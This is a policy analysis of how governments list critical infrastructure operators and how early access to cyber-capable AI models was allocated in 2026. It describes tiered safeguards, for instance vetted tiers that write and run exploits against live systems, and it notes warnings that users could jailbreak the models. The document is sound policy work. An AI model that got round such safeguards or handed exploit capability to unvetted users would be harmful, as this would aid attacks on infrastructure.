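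CISA is recovering from staffing cuts. In September it was close to filling hundreds of critical vacancies (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*), and in October it announced a yearlong review of its services (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). Some of the benefits may therefore change before a developer could build a programme around them.

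For almost twenty years, each sector had a coordinating council in which companies could advise officials privately, under an exemption from the law on open advisory committees. DHS ended that arrangement in March 2025. Its replacement, announced in July 2026, is the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. It has councils for the sectors, for problems that cross sectors, for industries that don't fit neatly into one sector, and for regions. CISA was still setting up the new structure in September.

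ANCHOR-CI gives the sectors a named official who decides on members by name, which they had lacked. A former CISA official writes in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration* that the agency's director now approves or removes every member of the sector councils. Hayden goes further, saying the director can add individual companies to existing sectors. If he is right, a company like the pump-software firm could at last get a definite answer.

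A developer could check a council seat much more easily than a claim to be "in the water sector", but a seat would be a poor measure of need. The councils exist to advise the government, and a large utility or a trade association can spare someone for meetings more easily than a water system with 18 employees. The same former official recalls that membership of the old councils could be stagnant and that each sector's rules created barriers for newcomers.

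### How CISA narrows the sectors for scarce services

When CISA has a limited supply of something, it doesn't offer it to all sixteen sectors. In 2023 Congress directed the agency to provide infrastructure organisations with commercial services that detect threats and reduce vulnerabilities. A fact sheet, CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity Shared Services Program* (2025), names five sectors as eligible:

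- energy
- water and wastewater
- communications
- healthcare and public health
- transportation

Even for organisations in one of the five, CISA decides eligibility separately for each service and gives priority to high-risk sectors and organisations. Anyone can download the programme's three open-source tools. CISA therefore rations only the services that cost money for each extra user, which is similar to how IAPS proposed that developers treat riskier and safer AI capabilities.

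An AI developer could copy this design by choosing a few sectors, publishing the choice, and ranking applicants within them by risk. CISA's five sectors differ from Anthropic's first choices in April, which were mostly large technology companies and included a bank. The five include neither financial services nor information technology, possibly because big banks and software companies can buy their own protection, though the fact sheet doesn't give a reason. Both choices are defensible, since CISA's covers organisations whose failure would directly affect the public and Anthropic's covers those that can repair software for everyone else.

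The shared services programme also leaves much discretion over which organisations within a priority sector receive services. The fact sheet gives no thresholds for its "risk-based criteria", and it provides an email address for organisations that want to know whether they qualify. A rural hospital can learn from the fact sheet that healthcare has priority, but not how it ranks against other hospitals. Funding is also annual, so an organisation that qualifies one year may find no service the next.

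### The incident-reporting test

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) comes closest to providing a test for individual organisations. It will require covered organisations to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Congress told CISA to define which organisations are covered, because they need to know whether these deadlines apply to them.

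CISA published its proposed rule in April 2024. An organisation must first operate in one of the sixteen sectors. It then needs to meet only one of two tests, which Fisher Phillips' *New Federal Cybersecurity Reporting Rules are on Their Way* sets out:

- Size: it is larger than the Small Business Administration's limit for a small business in its industry. Depending on the industry, the limit is generally between 100 and 1,500 employees or between $2.25 million and $47 million in annual revenue.
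- Sector criteria: it does something that CISA considers important in its sector, whatever its size. In the 2024 proposal, examples include running a water system that serves more than 3,300 people, running a hospital with at least 100 beds, and selling software for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves.

The table applies both laws to four invented organisations, as if each could be in the US or the EU. The hospital group and the water supplier come from the NIS2 examples, and the supplier here serves 5,000 people.

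| Organisation | NIS2 | Proposed CIRCIA rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital group, 400 staff | Essential entity | Covered by size |
| Water supplier, 18 staff | Outside, unless a state identifies it | Covered by sector criteria |
| Pump-software company, 25 staff | Outside | Covered by sector criteria |
| Shopping mall owner, $200m revenue | Outside | Covered by size |

The CIRCIA proposal handles the two small organisations better than NIS2 does. The number of people a water supplier serves is a fair measure of the harm an attack could do, and it is about as easy to check as the number of staff. The proposal also covers a company that writes software for infrastructure, which the NIS2 annexes omit. But it covers the mall owner too, because its size test applies in all sixteen sectors, including commercial facilities.

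The American size limits are also much higher than NIS2's threshold of 50 staff. In some industries a company with 1,000 employees still counts as small, so it could be covered only under the sector criteria.

CISA estimated that its proposal would cover more than 300,000 organisations. That is about fifteen times the number registered under NIS2 in Germany, which has roughly a quarter of the US population. The estimate excludes the smaller and less important organisations that the two tests remove, so the sixteen sectors must contain many more. As with NIS2, a developer would still have to choose among them.

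Some in industry and Congress also argue that the proposal covers far more organisations than the 2022 act intended, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025). CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for a final rule and planned to finish by May 2026, but instead held public meetings to collect more comments. It specifically asked whether to change or drop the size test, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*. Many participants wanted to drop it. CISA made no commitment, but its officials repeatedly asked for concrete ideas on refining the sector criteria, according to Covington's *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead* (2026).

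Dropping the size test would probably make the rule a better guide for early access, though the test's opponents mainly want less paperwork. The mall owner would lose its place unless a sector criterion applied to it, while the water supplier and the pump-software company would keep theirs. The list would be shorter, and CISA would have picked the organisations on it for what they do. Other large organisations that meet no sector criterion would also drop out, and a few might deserve early access.

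CISA sent a final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and Mascellino reported that it was still pending on 10 November. Wiley pointed out in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the text is not public, so nobody outside the government can tell how much CISA has changed the rule's coverage. The firm added that such reviews have often taken only a few weeks.

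For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, and no company can show that CIRCIA covers it. A final rule would let companies work out whether they are covered, but the proposal does not require them to register in advance. Many would first tell CISA that they consider themselves covered when they report an attack, which is too late for a programme meant to help them prevent one.

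## Shorter lists of the most important operators

About 200 organisations had access to Mythos in June 2026. Germany's NIS2 register alone lists about 100 times as many, and CISA's estimate of the number covered by its incident-reporting rule is about 1,500 times as high.

Even with 2,000 places, the developer could admit only about a tenth of the organizations on the German register. Someone therefore has to rank the members of a broad category before a developer can use it to ration access.

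Governments have ranked operators before because they also have a limited supply of inspectors, intelligence briefings and security clearances. The table compares their shorter lists.

| List | Who decides | Test | Number | Names public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU critical entities | Each member state | An incident would significantly disrupt an essential service | Still incomplete | No duty to publish |
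| US Section 9 list (2013) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A cyber incident could be catastrophic for a region or the nation | No fixed size | No |
| US systemically important entities (2024) | CISA | Failure could cause cascading national harm | Fewer than 500 | No |
| CISA's priority companies (2026) | CISA | Vital to the country and of interest to adversaries | About 100 | CISA gave only the number |
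| Australia's Systems of National Significance | Minister for Home Affairs | The asset is of national significance | 168 in 2023 | No |
| UK critical third parties in finance | Treasury | Failure could threaten the financial system | Decided case by case | Yes |

### Critical entities in the EU

Under the CER directive, formally the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2022), an organisation becomes a critical entity when a member state identifies it as one. The state must find that

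- the organisation provides at least one essential service,
- it operates in that country and has its critical infrastructure there, and
- an incident would significantly disrupt that service, or other essential services that depend on it.

Governments do most of the ranking when they decide what counts as significant. They must consider how many people use the service, how far other sectors depend on it, how severe and long the effects could be, and the organisation's market share. They must also consider the area affected, making allowance for isolated regions, and whether users have an alternative. The directive does not weight these factors. The European Commission (2025) published non-binding guidelines to make governments apply the criteria more consistently.

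The invented water supplier with 18 staff and 5,000 customers has few users and a tiny market share, which count against listing it. If it serves an island with no other source of water, its isolation and the lack of an alternative count in favour. Governments could reasonably disagree about whether to list it.

Still, the supplier could be listed under the CER directive, whereas NIS2's size threshold would exclude it. The law firm DLA Piper's *CER Directive enters a new phase as "critical entity" designation deadline arrives* (2026) gives a small water operator as its example of an organisation that the directive can cover at any size.

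The CER criteria measure harm much better than staff numbers do, but they weren't written for cyber attacks. The directive covers floods, sabotage, pandemics and other hazards, and leaves cybersecurity to NIS2. A food warehouse could rank high because its loss would empty a region's shops, even if it runs little software that an AI model could examine.

Two other provisions would help with early access. Member states must support their critical entities, for example with guidance, exercises and training, so the status already brings help as well as duties. States must also set conditions under which critical entities can request background checks on people in sensitive roles, including anyone with remote access to control systems. A developer worried about misuse by an operator's own staff could ask for such a check. (Banks, financial market infrastructure and digital infrastructure are exempt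 from this part of the directive, though states must still identify the critical entities among them.)

Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities, and then a month to notify each one. Finland, where each ministry picks the entities in its own sector, had almost finished by 9 July, according to Traficom's *Identification of entities critical to society's resilience nearing completion* (2026). Teige's *Denmark Misses a Security Deadline* (2026) reported that Denmark was still identifying operators almost four months after the deadline. Some countries had not put the directive into national law, and on 7 May the Commission referred seven of them, including Spain and Sweden, to the EU's Court of Justice, according to Forrester's *Brussels Takes Seven Member States To Court Over CER*.

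DLA Piper also expects Germany and the Czech Republic to use self-assessment, as NIS2 does, so a company that claims to be critical might be relying only on its own reading of the law.

A developer could not use even finished national lists to compare operators across borders. Dividing 200 places equally among 27 countries would give each about seven, which makes little sense when Germany has more than a hundred times the population of Malta. If the developer ignored borders, it would have to decide whether a Finnish port matters more than an Italian hospital, and the directive has no method for that. Governments report to the Commission only the number of critical entities in each sector and any thresholds they used.

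The directive has one European tier. An operator that provides the same or similar essential services in at least six member states can become a "critical entity of particular European significance", and governments must tell the Commission which operators meet this condition. Eligibility depends on how many countries an operator serves, so a company that supplied electricity to all of France and nowhere else would not qualify.

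### From the Section 9 list to systemically important entities

The United States has kept a short list based on cyber risk since 2013. Section 9 of President Obama's Executive Order 13636, *Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2013), required the Secretary of Homeland Security to identify infrastructure where a cyber incident "could reasonably result in catastrophic regional or national effects". The secretary had to apply consistent criteria and update the list every year. The order excluded commercial IT products from the list, and these include much of the software that Mythos is good at examining.

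The secretary also had to notify the listed operators confidentially, explain the decision and let them ask for reconsideration. Operators in Ireland can similarly respond to a proposed identification under the CER directive before it becomes final, according to the law firm Matheson's *Critical entity designation in Ireland*. Both procedures serve operators the government has picked, some of whom would rather not be listed. An early-access programme would mostly need a way for operators to contest being left out.

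The executive order gave listed operators one benefit that resembles early access. It directed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to speed up security clearances for infrastructure companies' staff, starting with Section 9 operators. DHS could do this without publishing anything because it both kept the list and ran the clearance programme. With AI models, the government holds the list but a private company grants access.

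DHS was still updating the list annually in 2018, according to its *Support to Critical Infrastructure at Greatest Risk ("Section 9 Report") Summary* (2018). But in recommendations published by CISA (2023), the agency's outside advisers stressed the shortcomings of the Section 9 process and urged CISA to replace that process with its newer work on "systemically important entities".

In *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (NSM-22), President Biden (2024) told CISA to identify organisations that control infrastructure whose failure could cause "nationally significant and cascading" harm to security, the economy, or public health or safety. Sector risk management agencies can nominate organisations for the list, which is meant to guide federal help, including operational resources. Regulators can also take the list into account when they set requirements.

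The new list names organisations, so it suits early access better than a list of assets. The word "cascading" also directs attention to companies that many others depend on. The hypothetical pump-software company could in principle qualify if an attack on it would spread through enough water utilities, though 300 small ones may be too few for national significance.

In the White House's *Background Press Call on the National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure* (2024), officials said their list of the most important operators had fewer than 500 organisations and that they were still checking it with industry. That is fewer than two and a half organisations for each of the 200 places. A developer would still have to choose among them, but it could realistically consider 500 applicants one by one.

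It is harder to know whether the list is any good. NSM-22 did not specify a method for compiling it, as the Congressional Research Service points out, and outsiders can't inspect the list.

The separate classified list of 1,404 assets shows that a short list can also be a poor one. DHS sorted those assets by four kinds of harm: deaths, economic loss, the length of a mass evacuation and effects on national security. Only 88 reached the top level, few enough to be manageable. Yet CISA and other users told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that the results were of little use. The choice of measures may be part of the reason, since the length of an evacuation is a sensible way to compare dams but irrelevant to a payment network.

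### CISA's hundred companies

CISA's newest list is much shorter. The agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, said in November 2026 that it had picked about 100 companies for talks on strengthening their systems (Starks, 2026, *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*).

CISA chose these companies in two steps. A cross-government working group first identified companies whose functions matter most to the economy, public health and safety, national security and defence. CISA then compared those companies with five to six years of intelligence about what adversaries seemed to value, such as where they had positioned themselves inside networks before a possible attack. Companies that appeared in both made the list. This fits CISA's broader move from whole sectors towards what Andersen calls the "crown jewels" of infrastructure, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA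 is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*.

This is the only American list that would fit into 200 places with room to spare. It also draws on intelligence, an advantage over the other lists because a developer has no good way to find out which operators hostile states are studying.

But most of that intelligence predates models like Mythos. If AI makes attacks cheaper, criminals may go after operators that foreign governments have ignored, such as small hospitals that would pay a ransom. A list based on those governments' past interest would miss these operators.

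The number 100 is also a little misleading because it leaves out suppliers. Andersen explained that if a port is especially important, CISA also needs to talk to the companies that supply its energy and telecommunications. If each of the 100 companies depends on two suppliers that aren't already on the list and that it doesn't share with the others, the total becomes 300, which is more than the 200 places.

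### Australia and the United Kingdom

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act lets the Minister for Home Affairs privately declare an individual critical infrastructure asset to be a System of National Significance. The minister considers how the asset's failure would affect the economy, society, defence and national security, and how much other infrastructure depends on it. The government had declared 168 by 2023, and the number may have grown since. It can order the operators to assess their systems for vulnerabilities, which a model like Mythos could help with. Operators know their assets' status, but the law restricts whom they may tell.

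The United Kingdom has paid more attention to suppliers. The Treasury can designate a company that serves banks and other financial firms as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury names these companies in public regulations, so a developer could look them up.

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, contains a similar power for other sectors. It would let regulators designate an essential service's supplier if an incident at the supplier could disrupt the service and significantly affect the economy or daily life. That might cover the pump-software company, which NIS2 leaves out. Of these models, the British one is the most useful for reaching companies that can write patches.

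### The secrecy problem

If a gas company applies for early access and claims to be a systemically important entity, the developer can confirm that the company exists and owns pipelines, but it can't confirm the claim because the list is secret. The EU has a milder version of this problem. The CER directive does not require governments to publish the names of critical entities, and authorities must protect those entities' security and commercial interests when exchanging confidential information.

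A published list would solve the developer's problem, but it would also show attackers whom to target. Anyone can already guess that a country's main electricity grid and largest port are important, so listing them reveals little. The pump-software company's importance becomes clear only when someone maps its customers, and a public list would save attackers that work. Unfortunately, an official listing is also most valuable for a company like this, since a developer would be unlikely to pick it without one.

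Keeping the list secret may not be enough either. If a developer admitted only listed operators, any company that announced its early access would reveal that it was on the list. The developer's customer records would also gradually become a partial copy of the list, which someone could steal.

The European Commission dealt with a related conflict in its draft guidelines on high-risk AI. For some infrastructure uses, whether an AI system counts as high-risk depends on whether its operator is a critical entity, so the system's provider might want to know. According to McCann FitzGerald, however, the draft doesn't require operators to disclose this status to providers. An operator can instead state in its purchasing documents that the system must meet the high-risk requirements.

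That works for an ordinary purchase because the supplier only has to know which standard to meet. But with early access, the supplier is deciding whether to provide the model at all, so it needs some evidence that the applicant qualifies. A contract clause in which the applicant demands a certain standard is not evidence that the applicant qualifies.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) would let operators keep their CER status from most of their AI suppliers. Under a rule based on the CER list, operators would have to give up some of that privacy to get early access. The draft would not directly settle the question for cyber defense tools, because it is not binding and AI systems used solely for cybersecurity fall outside this high-risk category. It also does not forbid operators to reveal their status.

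### Proving membership without publishing the list

The simplest option is for the government to vouch for applicants. The developer would send an applicant's name to the agency that keeps the list, and the agency would confirm whether the applicant is on it, as ENISA might do with its proposed NIS2 registry. If the list had only a few hundred operators, a small office could probably handle the requests.

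The agency would need legal authority to answer, and enough staff to do it within days. It should also answer only with the applicant's consent, or anyone posing as a developer could submit thousands of names and reconstruct the list. A larger drawback is that officials would gain influence over who receives a private company's product. An operator they turned down would struggle to challenge the decision if both the list and the reasons were secret.

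CISA could hide which organisations are on its priority list by also endorsing some that are not. If it endorsed 300 companies and only 100 were on the list, an endorsement would no longer prove that a company was one of the 100. But less important companies would then compete for the same places.

The agency could give each listed operator a signed certificate, which is a short digital statement signed with a secret key that only the agency holds. Any developer could check the signature with the matching public key, so the agency would not have to answer each request. The statement could read "eligible for early access until 30 June 2027" and leave out which list the operator is on and why.

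Certificates would take longer to set up, using up more of the head start. EU countries would have to agree on a format, or developers would have to learn to check up to 27 different ones. The agency would also need a way to cancel stolen certificates and those of operators that lose their status. Governments may review their CER lists as rarely as every four years, so the certificates should expire much sooner.

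The operator could also show the developer its official notice. This is the cheapest option, and it could start right away in any country that has sent its notices. But few people outside government have seen a genuine notice, so a developer might not recognise a forgery. An operator that applied to five AI companies would also leave each of them with a copy of a sensitive letter to protect. Australian operators might not be allowed to show theirs, and a German operator might have no letter to show if Germany adopts self-assessment.

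For a list of a few hundred operators, vouching looks best, since it needs no new technology and keeps most of the list out of private hands. Certificates would make more sense if thousands of operators were applying to several developers. Until an agency offers either, a developer could accept official notices and, with the operator's permission, call the agency to confirm they are real.

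## How early access was shared out in 2026

Developers gave out early access without waiting for governments to vouch for recipients. Between April and October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government made a series of separate decisions about who would get it. They cited critical infrastructure in most of these decisions, but no published rule required an organisation to hold a legal designation.

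| Date | Step | Who chose | Stated rule | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Project Glasswing starts | Anthropic | Builds or maintains critical software | About 50 organisations |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber preview | OpenAI | Defends critical infrastructure and does specialised, authorised security work | Not given |
| 2 June | Glasswing expands | Anthropic, after talks with the US government and others | An attack on its code could be catastrophic | About 150 more |
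| 26 June | Annex A | US Commerce Secretary | Its name is on the annex | More than 100 US institutions |
| 3 September | Daybreak for America | OpenAI | Provides essential services or has few security resources | Part of a $1 billion global commitment |
| 8 October | Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | Anthropic | Protects other organisations' operational technology | 11 founding partners |

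### Glasswing's first partners

On 7 April Anthropic named eleven outside partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the Linux Foundation; and JPMorganChase. It did not name the 40 or more other organisations in the programme. JPMorganChase was the only named partner outside the technology industry.

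Anthropic chose these partners because attackers everywhere target the same widely used software, and the partners' systems make up a very large part of it. For example, Mythos Preview had combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Once the maintainers had patched the kernel, any hospital or utility could install the update without using the model.

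Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits for partners, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) the model reads and $125 per million it writes. The announcement directed open-source maintainers to a separate programme but gave other companies no way to apply to Glasswing.

Companies that make or run operational technology soon objected to being left out. Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* cites four people familiar with the discussions, who said that industry representatives had voiced their frustration at roundtables and listening sessions. One said that the people who chose the first partners "weren't thinking in those terms". American Water, one of the largest regulated water utilities in the United States, was among the organisations that took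 their concerns about Mythos and AI-driven attacks to the Office of the National Cyber Director.

The companies had a good argument, because patching Linux or Windows does little to protect against a flaw in an industrial controller. Hackers backed by Iran had recently disrupted control systems in several US infrastructure sectors by targeting equipment made by Rockwell Automation, which was not among Glasswing's named partners.

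Access alone would not have solved the problem. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cybersecurity official, told Nextgov/FCW that once companies can test their systems, they have to decide where to start. Operators also depend on equipment makers for many repairs, which is a reason to give those makers the model before most of their customers.

By mid-June Glasswing included at least one specialist in this field, Dragos, which sells security software for industrial systems. When it joined, Dragos argued that developers had built and tested most AI bug-finding on ordinary IT, while industrial software stays in service much longer. Dragos can look for flaws on behalf of many utilities, so its admission partly met the complaint, but it did not help utilities that wanted to use the model themselves.

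### OpenAI's preview for infrastructure defenders

OpenAI announced GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May as a limited preview for defenders responsible for critical infrastructure. Early access here meant fewer safeguards, because OpenAI had trained the model mainly to refuse fewer security tasks and did not expect it to be much more capable than the public GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses a known vulnerability to illustrate the three levels of access. The public model refuses to write a working exploit for it, or offers a safer substitute. The version for defenders vetted through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme writes the exploit, but only GPT‑5.5‑Cyber will also run it against a live system.

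OpenAI announced the preview for infrastructure defenders, but its table of access levels describes the work each level is for and does not mention infrastructure. GPT-5.5-Cyber is for tasks such as penetration testing, in which a company authorises someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. OpenAI also required stronger verification and account controls for this level.

Under OpenAI's advice, a power company whose staff only review code and install patches would do better with the middle level of access. A security firm hired to attack the company's network fits the description of GPT-5.5-Cyber more closely, even though it runs no infrastructure. OpenAI did not define "critical infrastructure" or announce how many organisations it had admitted. The term described whom the preview was meant to protect, but admission seems to have depended more on an applicant's work and identity.

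### Glasswing's expansion in June

On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, bringing the total to roughly 200. Anthropic said the new group covered industries with little representation in the first, including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. It also said that a successful attack on any partner's codebase could be catastrophic.

Because this criterion concerns code, it favours companies that write software over companies that run it. Many of the new partners were vendors. A water utility that buys all its control software has little code of its own to scan. Anthropic also estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect 100 million people. No American water utility serves anywhere near that many, while a large software supplier can reach that figure much more easily. The hypothetical pump-software company from the earlier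 examples would fall short, since an attack on it would affect 1.5 million people if each of its 300 utilities served 5,000.

Anthropic applied the 100 million figure only to "most" partners, so it was not a strict threshold. The company did not explain how it made the estimates or name the new members. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* cites sources who said they included Netskope, a cloud security company, and Rubrik, a data management company. Neither supplies power or water, but two names out of 150 are weak evidence about the whole group.

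The new sectors fit what the operational technology companies had asked for, but it is harder to establish whether their complaint caused the change. Anthropic said the expansion followed several weeks of work with its existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government, so the complaint could have reached it in several ways.

Anthropic soon made a separate offer to US states and other government agencies, inviting them to join a cyber defense group of at most 100 members (GovTech, *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos*, 2026). If every state had taken one place, only 50 would have been left for other agencies.

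### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, hours after Anthropic announced the expansion. Two of the order's clauses deal with who should get access.

The first gives the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, 30 days to issue directives and guidance. Among other things, these should "facilitate access" to cybersecurity tools for federal, state and local government bodies and for "operators of critical infrastructure". The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of such operators. The tools can include covered frontier models "where appropriate", meaning models that the director of the National Security Agency judges to have cyber capabilities above a classified threshold.

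The examples are surprising because a strict reading of the US statute, which requires a debilitating impact on the country, would exclude most of them. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, does not define "operators of critical infrastructure" or mention the statutory definition or the sixteen sectors. A rural hospital can be fairly sure that the clause covers it, but it is less clear whether the clause covers the pump-software company, which supplies operators but isn't one itself.

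The clause also guarantees the hospital very little. An agency can "facilitate" access by publishing advice, and officials decide when a covered frontier model is appropriate. Under its final section, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

The second clause concerns trusted partners, the organisations chosen to receive a covered frontier model before wider release. Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer would

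- ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model,
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and
- work with the government to select those partners.

The partners' early access is meant to "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure", so a partner doesn't have to operate any infrastructure. A chipmaker or a security company could serve that purpose just as well. The order contains no test for choosing partners, no limit on their number and no procedure for an organisation that is turned down.

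The two clauses could also favour different organisations. The first mentions small local institutions, while officials choosing trusted partners for a dangerous model would probably prefer large organisations with strong security. The order reserves no trusted-partner places for rural hospitals or anyone else in the first clause.

Some later measures helped utilities without giving them access to a model. The order directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators would work together to find vulnerabilities and distribute patches. S&P Global described the clearinghouse as a central channel between operators, the federal government and AI companies. It also reported that APPA, an association of local utilities, had used Department of Energy money to start a programme to assess its members' cybersecurity.

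### The June restriction and Annex A

The order stated that its section on frontier models did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export-control law to require a licence for Anthropic's models.

A 12 June letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Mythos 5 was the successor to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 was a version with safeguards that Anthropic had released to the public. Amazon and other companies had warned that users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards.

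Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it cut off all customers that same night, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). American defenders therefore lost access to the models because of a rule about foreigners.

Some of the roughly 200 Glasswing organisations kept access to the older Mythos Preview, according to Constantin (2026), *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, which cites a Bloomberg story. Dragos and Cisco confirmed that they still had it. For two weeks, an organisation's access to a Mythos model depended mainly on which version Anthropic had given it. Location could also matter. JPMorgan Chase cut off its staff in Hong Kong from Anthropic's models, according to Heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*.

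On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for the organisations listed in its Annex A, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that this exempted more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The letter did not change the restriction on Fable 5.

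Lutnick called the listed organisations "certain trusted partners", a term that also appears in the June order. Anthropic described them as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". Semafor and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* both quoted the letter, but neither named the organisations or reported any criteria Lutnick had used to choose them. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

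OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day to what Semafor called a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI itself said only that it was starting with a small group at the government's request and had told the government who was taking part. It is unclear from the published accounts whether officials had to approve the partners or were just told who they were, which would have given them less influence.

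The legal basis for Annex A was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department treated remote use of a model as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A customer with employees in Canada had already sued to overturn the 12 June letter. Annex A only lists exceptions to the licence requirement, so it would have no legal effect if a court struck down that requirement.

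### A list of names compared with a category

A named annex is easy to apply. Anthropic only had to compare each customer with a list, without interpreting "critical infrastructure" or counting anyone's staff. The government produced the annex only two weeks after the restriction, while the European Commission gave itself several months to write its access criteria.

Officials can also exclude a particular organisation that worries them. Semafor reported that the US government was concerned about Mythos reaching a partner too closely linked to China, apparently a South Korean telecommunications provider. A rule covering all telecommunications operators would have included that company, just as NIS2 registration is open to Kaspersky.

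The disadvantages become clear when an organization loses its place. Suppose the invented hospital group with 400 staff is on the annex and has hired five people to work through what the model finds. If the secretary removes the group, it can't argue that it still meets the criteria, because it doesn't know of any. The new staff may be left with many unconfirmed flaws.

Under NIS2, the same group would remain an essential entity until its figures had stayed below the limits for two accounting periods, or until legislators changed the law. That is far too slow for removing a partner that turns out to be a spy risk, but it lets a hospital plan around keeping its status.

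Officials can consider each name in an annex of 100, but not in one that lists the hundreds of thousands of users Anthropic expects to need such tools.

A government can choose organisations by name and still apply set criteria. The British Treasury designates critical third parties by name, but it applies a test set by law and publishes the result. Operators on the American Section 9 list could ask the government to reconsider. Lutnick could have published the criteria for Annex A and accepted requests for review while keeping the names secret. This would have taken some extra work, but the organisations he left out would have known what to change.

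### The unpublished framework

The administration completed the voluntary framework in August and decided not to publish it. Three sources told Axios that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). It was still unclear who the trusted partners would be, or whether they could include foreign governments.

People briefed at the White House described parts of the framework to Axios. According to its *Scoop*, a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the government's 30-day review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. The reported rules for handling a model inside government are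 fairly specific, but no comparable detail has emerged about who receives it next.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the technical threshold secret, since publishing it could show adversaries which capabilities worry the government most. The case for keeping the trusted-partner criteria secret is much weaker. A utility that knew the criteria could improve its security and apply. Without them, it doesn't know whether to approach the developer, CISA or the Commerce Department.

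Anthropic continued to expand Glasswing together with the US government. On 21 August it said the focus was on protectors of "critically important infrastructure" that meet strict security requirements. The same day, it opened another route to access that did not depend on infrastructure.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that companies on its Enterprise plan could scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't instruct the model to do anything else, such as write an exploit. Anthropic also began working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products in a similar way.

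A company needs a subscription and its own code to use Claude Security. A maker of mobile games qualifies as easily as an electricity company. Requiring companies to have their own code lowers the risk from each user, so the tool's developer has less need to rank them. This approach helps less with systems whose operators don't own the code, as is usual in water plants.

### Access for Europeans

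European organisations were in Glasswing before the June restriction. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a Financial Times report that the new partners came from countries friendly to the United States, including eight in Europe: France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium and Sweden.

Little is known about what happened to those partners after 12 June. Some may have kept Mythos Preview, but the only two companies that confirmed they had were American. The 26 June letter allowed listed US institutions to use Mythos 5. A French engineer at a listed American bank could therefore use it, while a French bank that ran the same software and faced the same attackers still had to wait for a licence. European officials told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington.

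Accounts differ on whether ENISA had access to lose in June. Heise and Constantin wrote that the restriction cut off its access. Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order* said the agency was invited and then refused access. The second version fits later reports better. According to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026), ENISA could only start in September, three months after Anthropic had promised it access.

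The Commission presented its action plan on 7 July, eleven days after Lutnick's second letter. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) linked the plan to Europe's reliance on American developers. The Commission could promise criteria for access, but it had no such model to provide.

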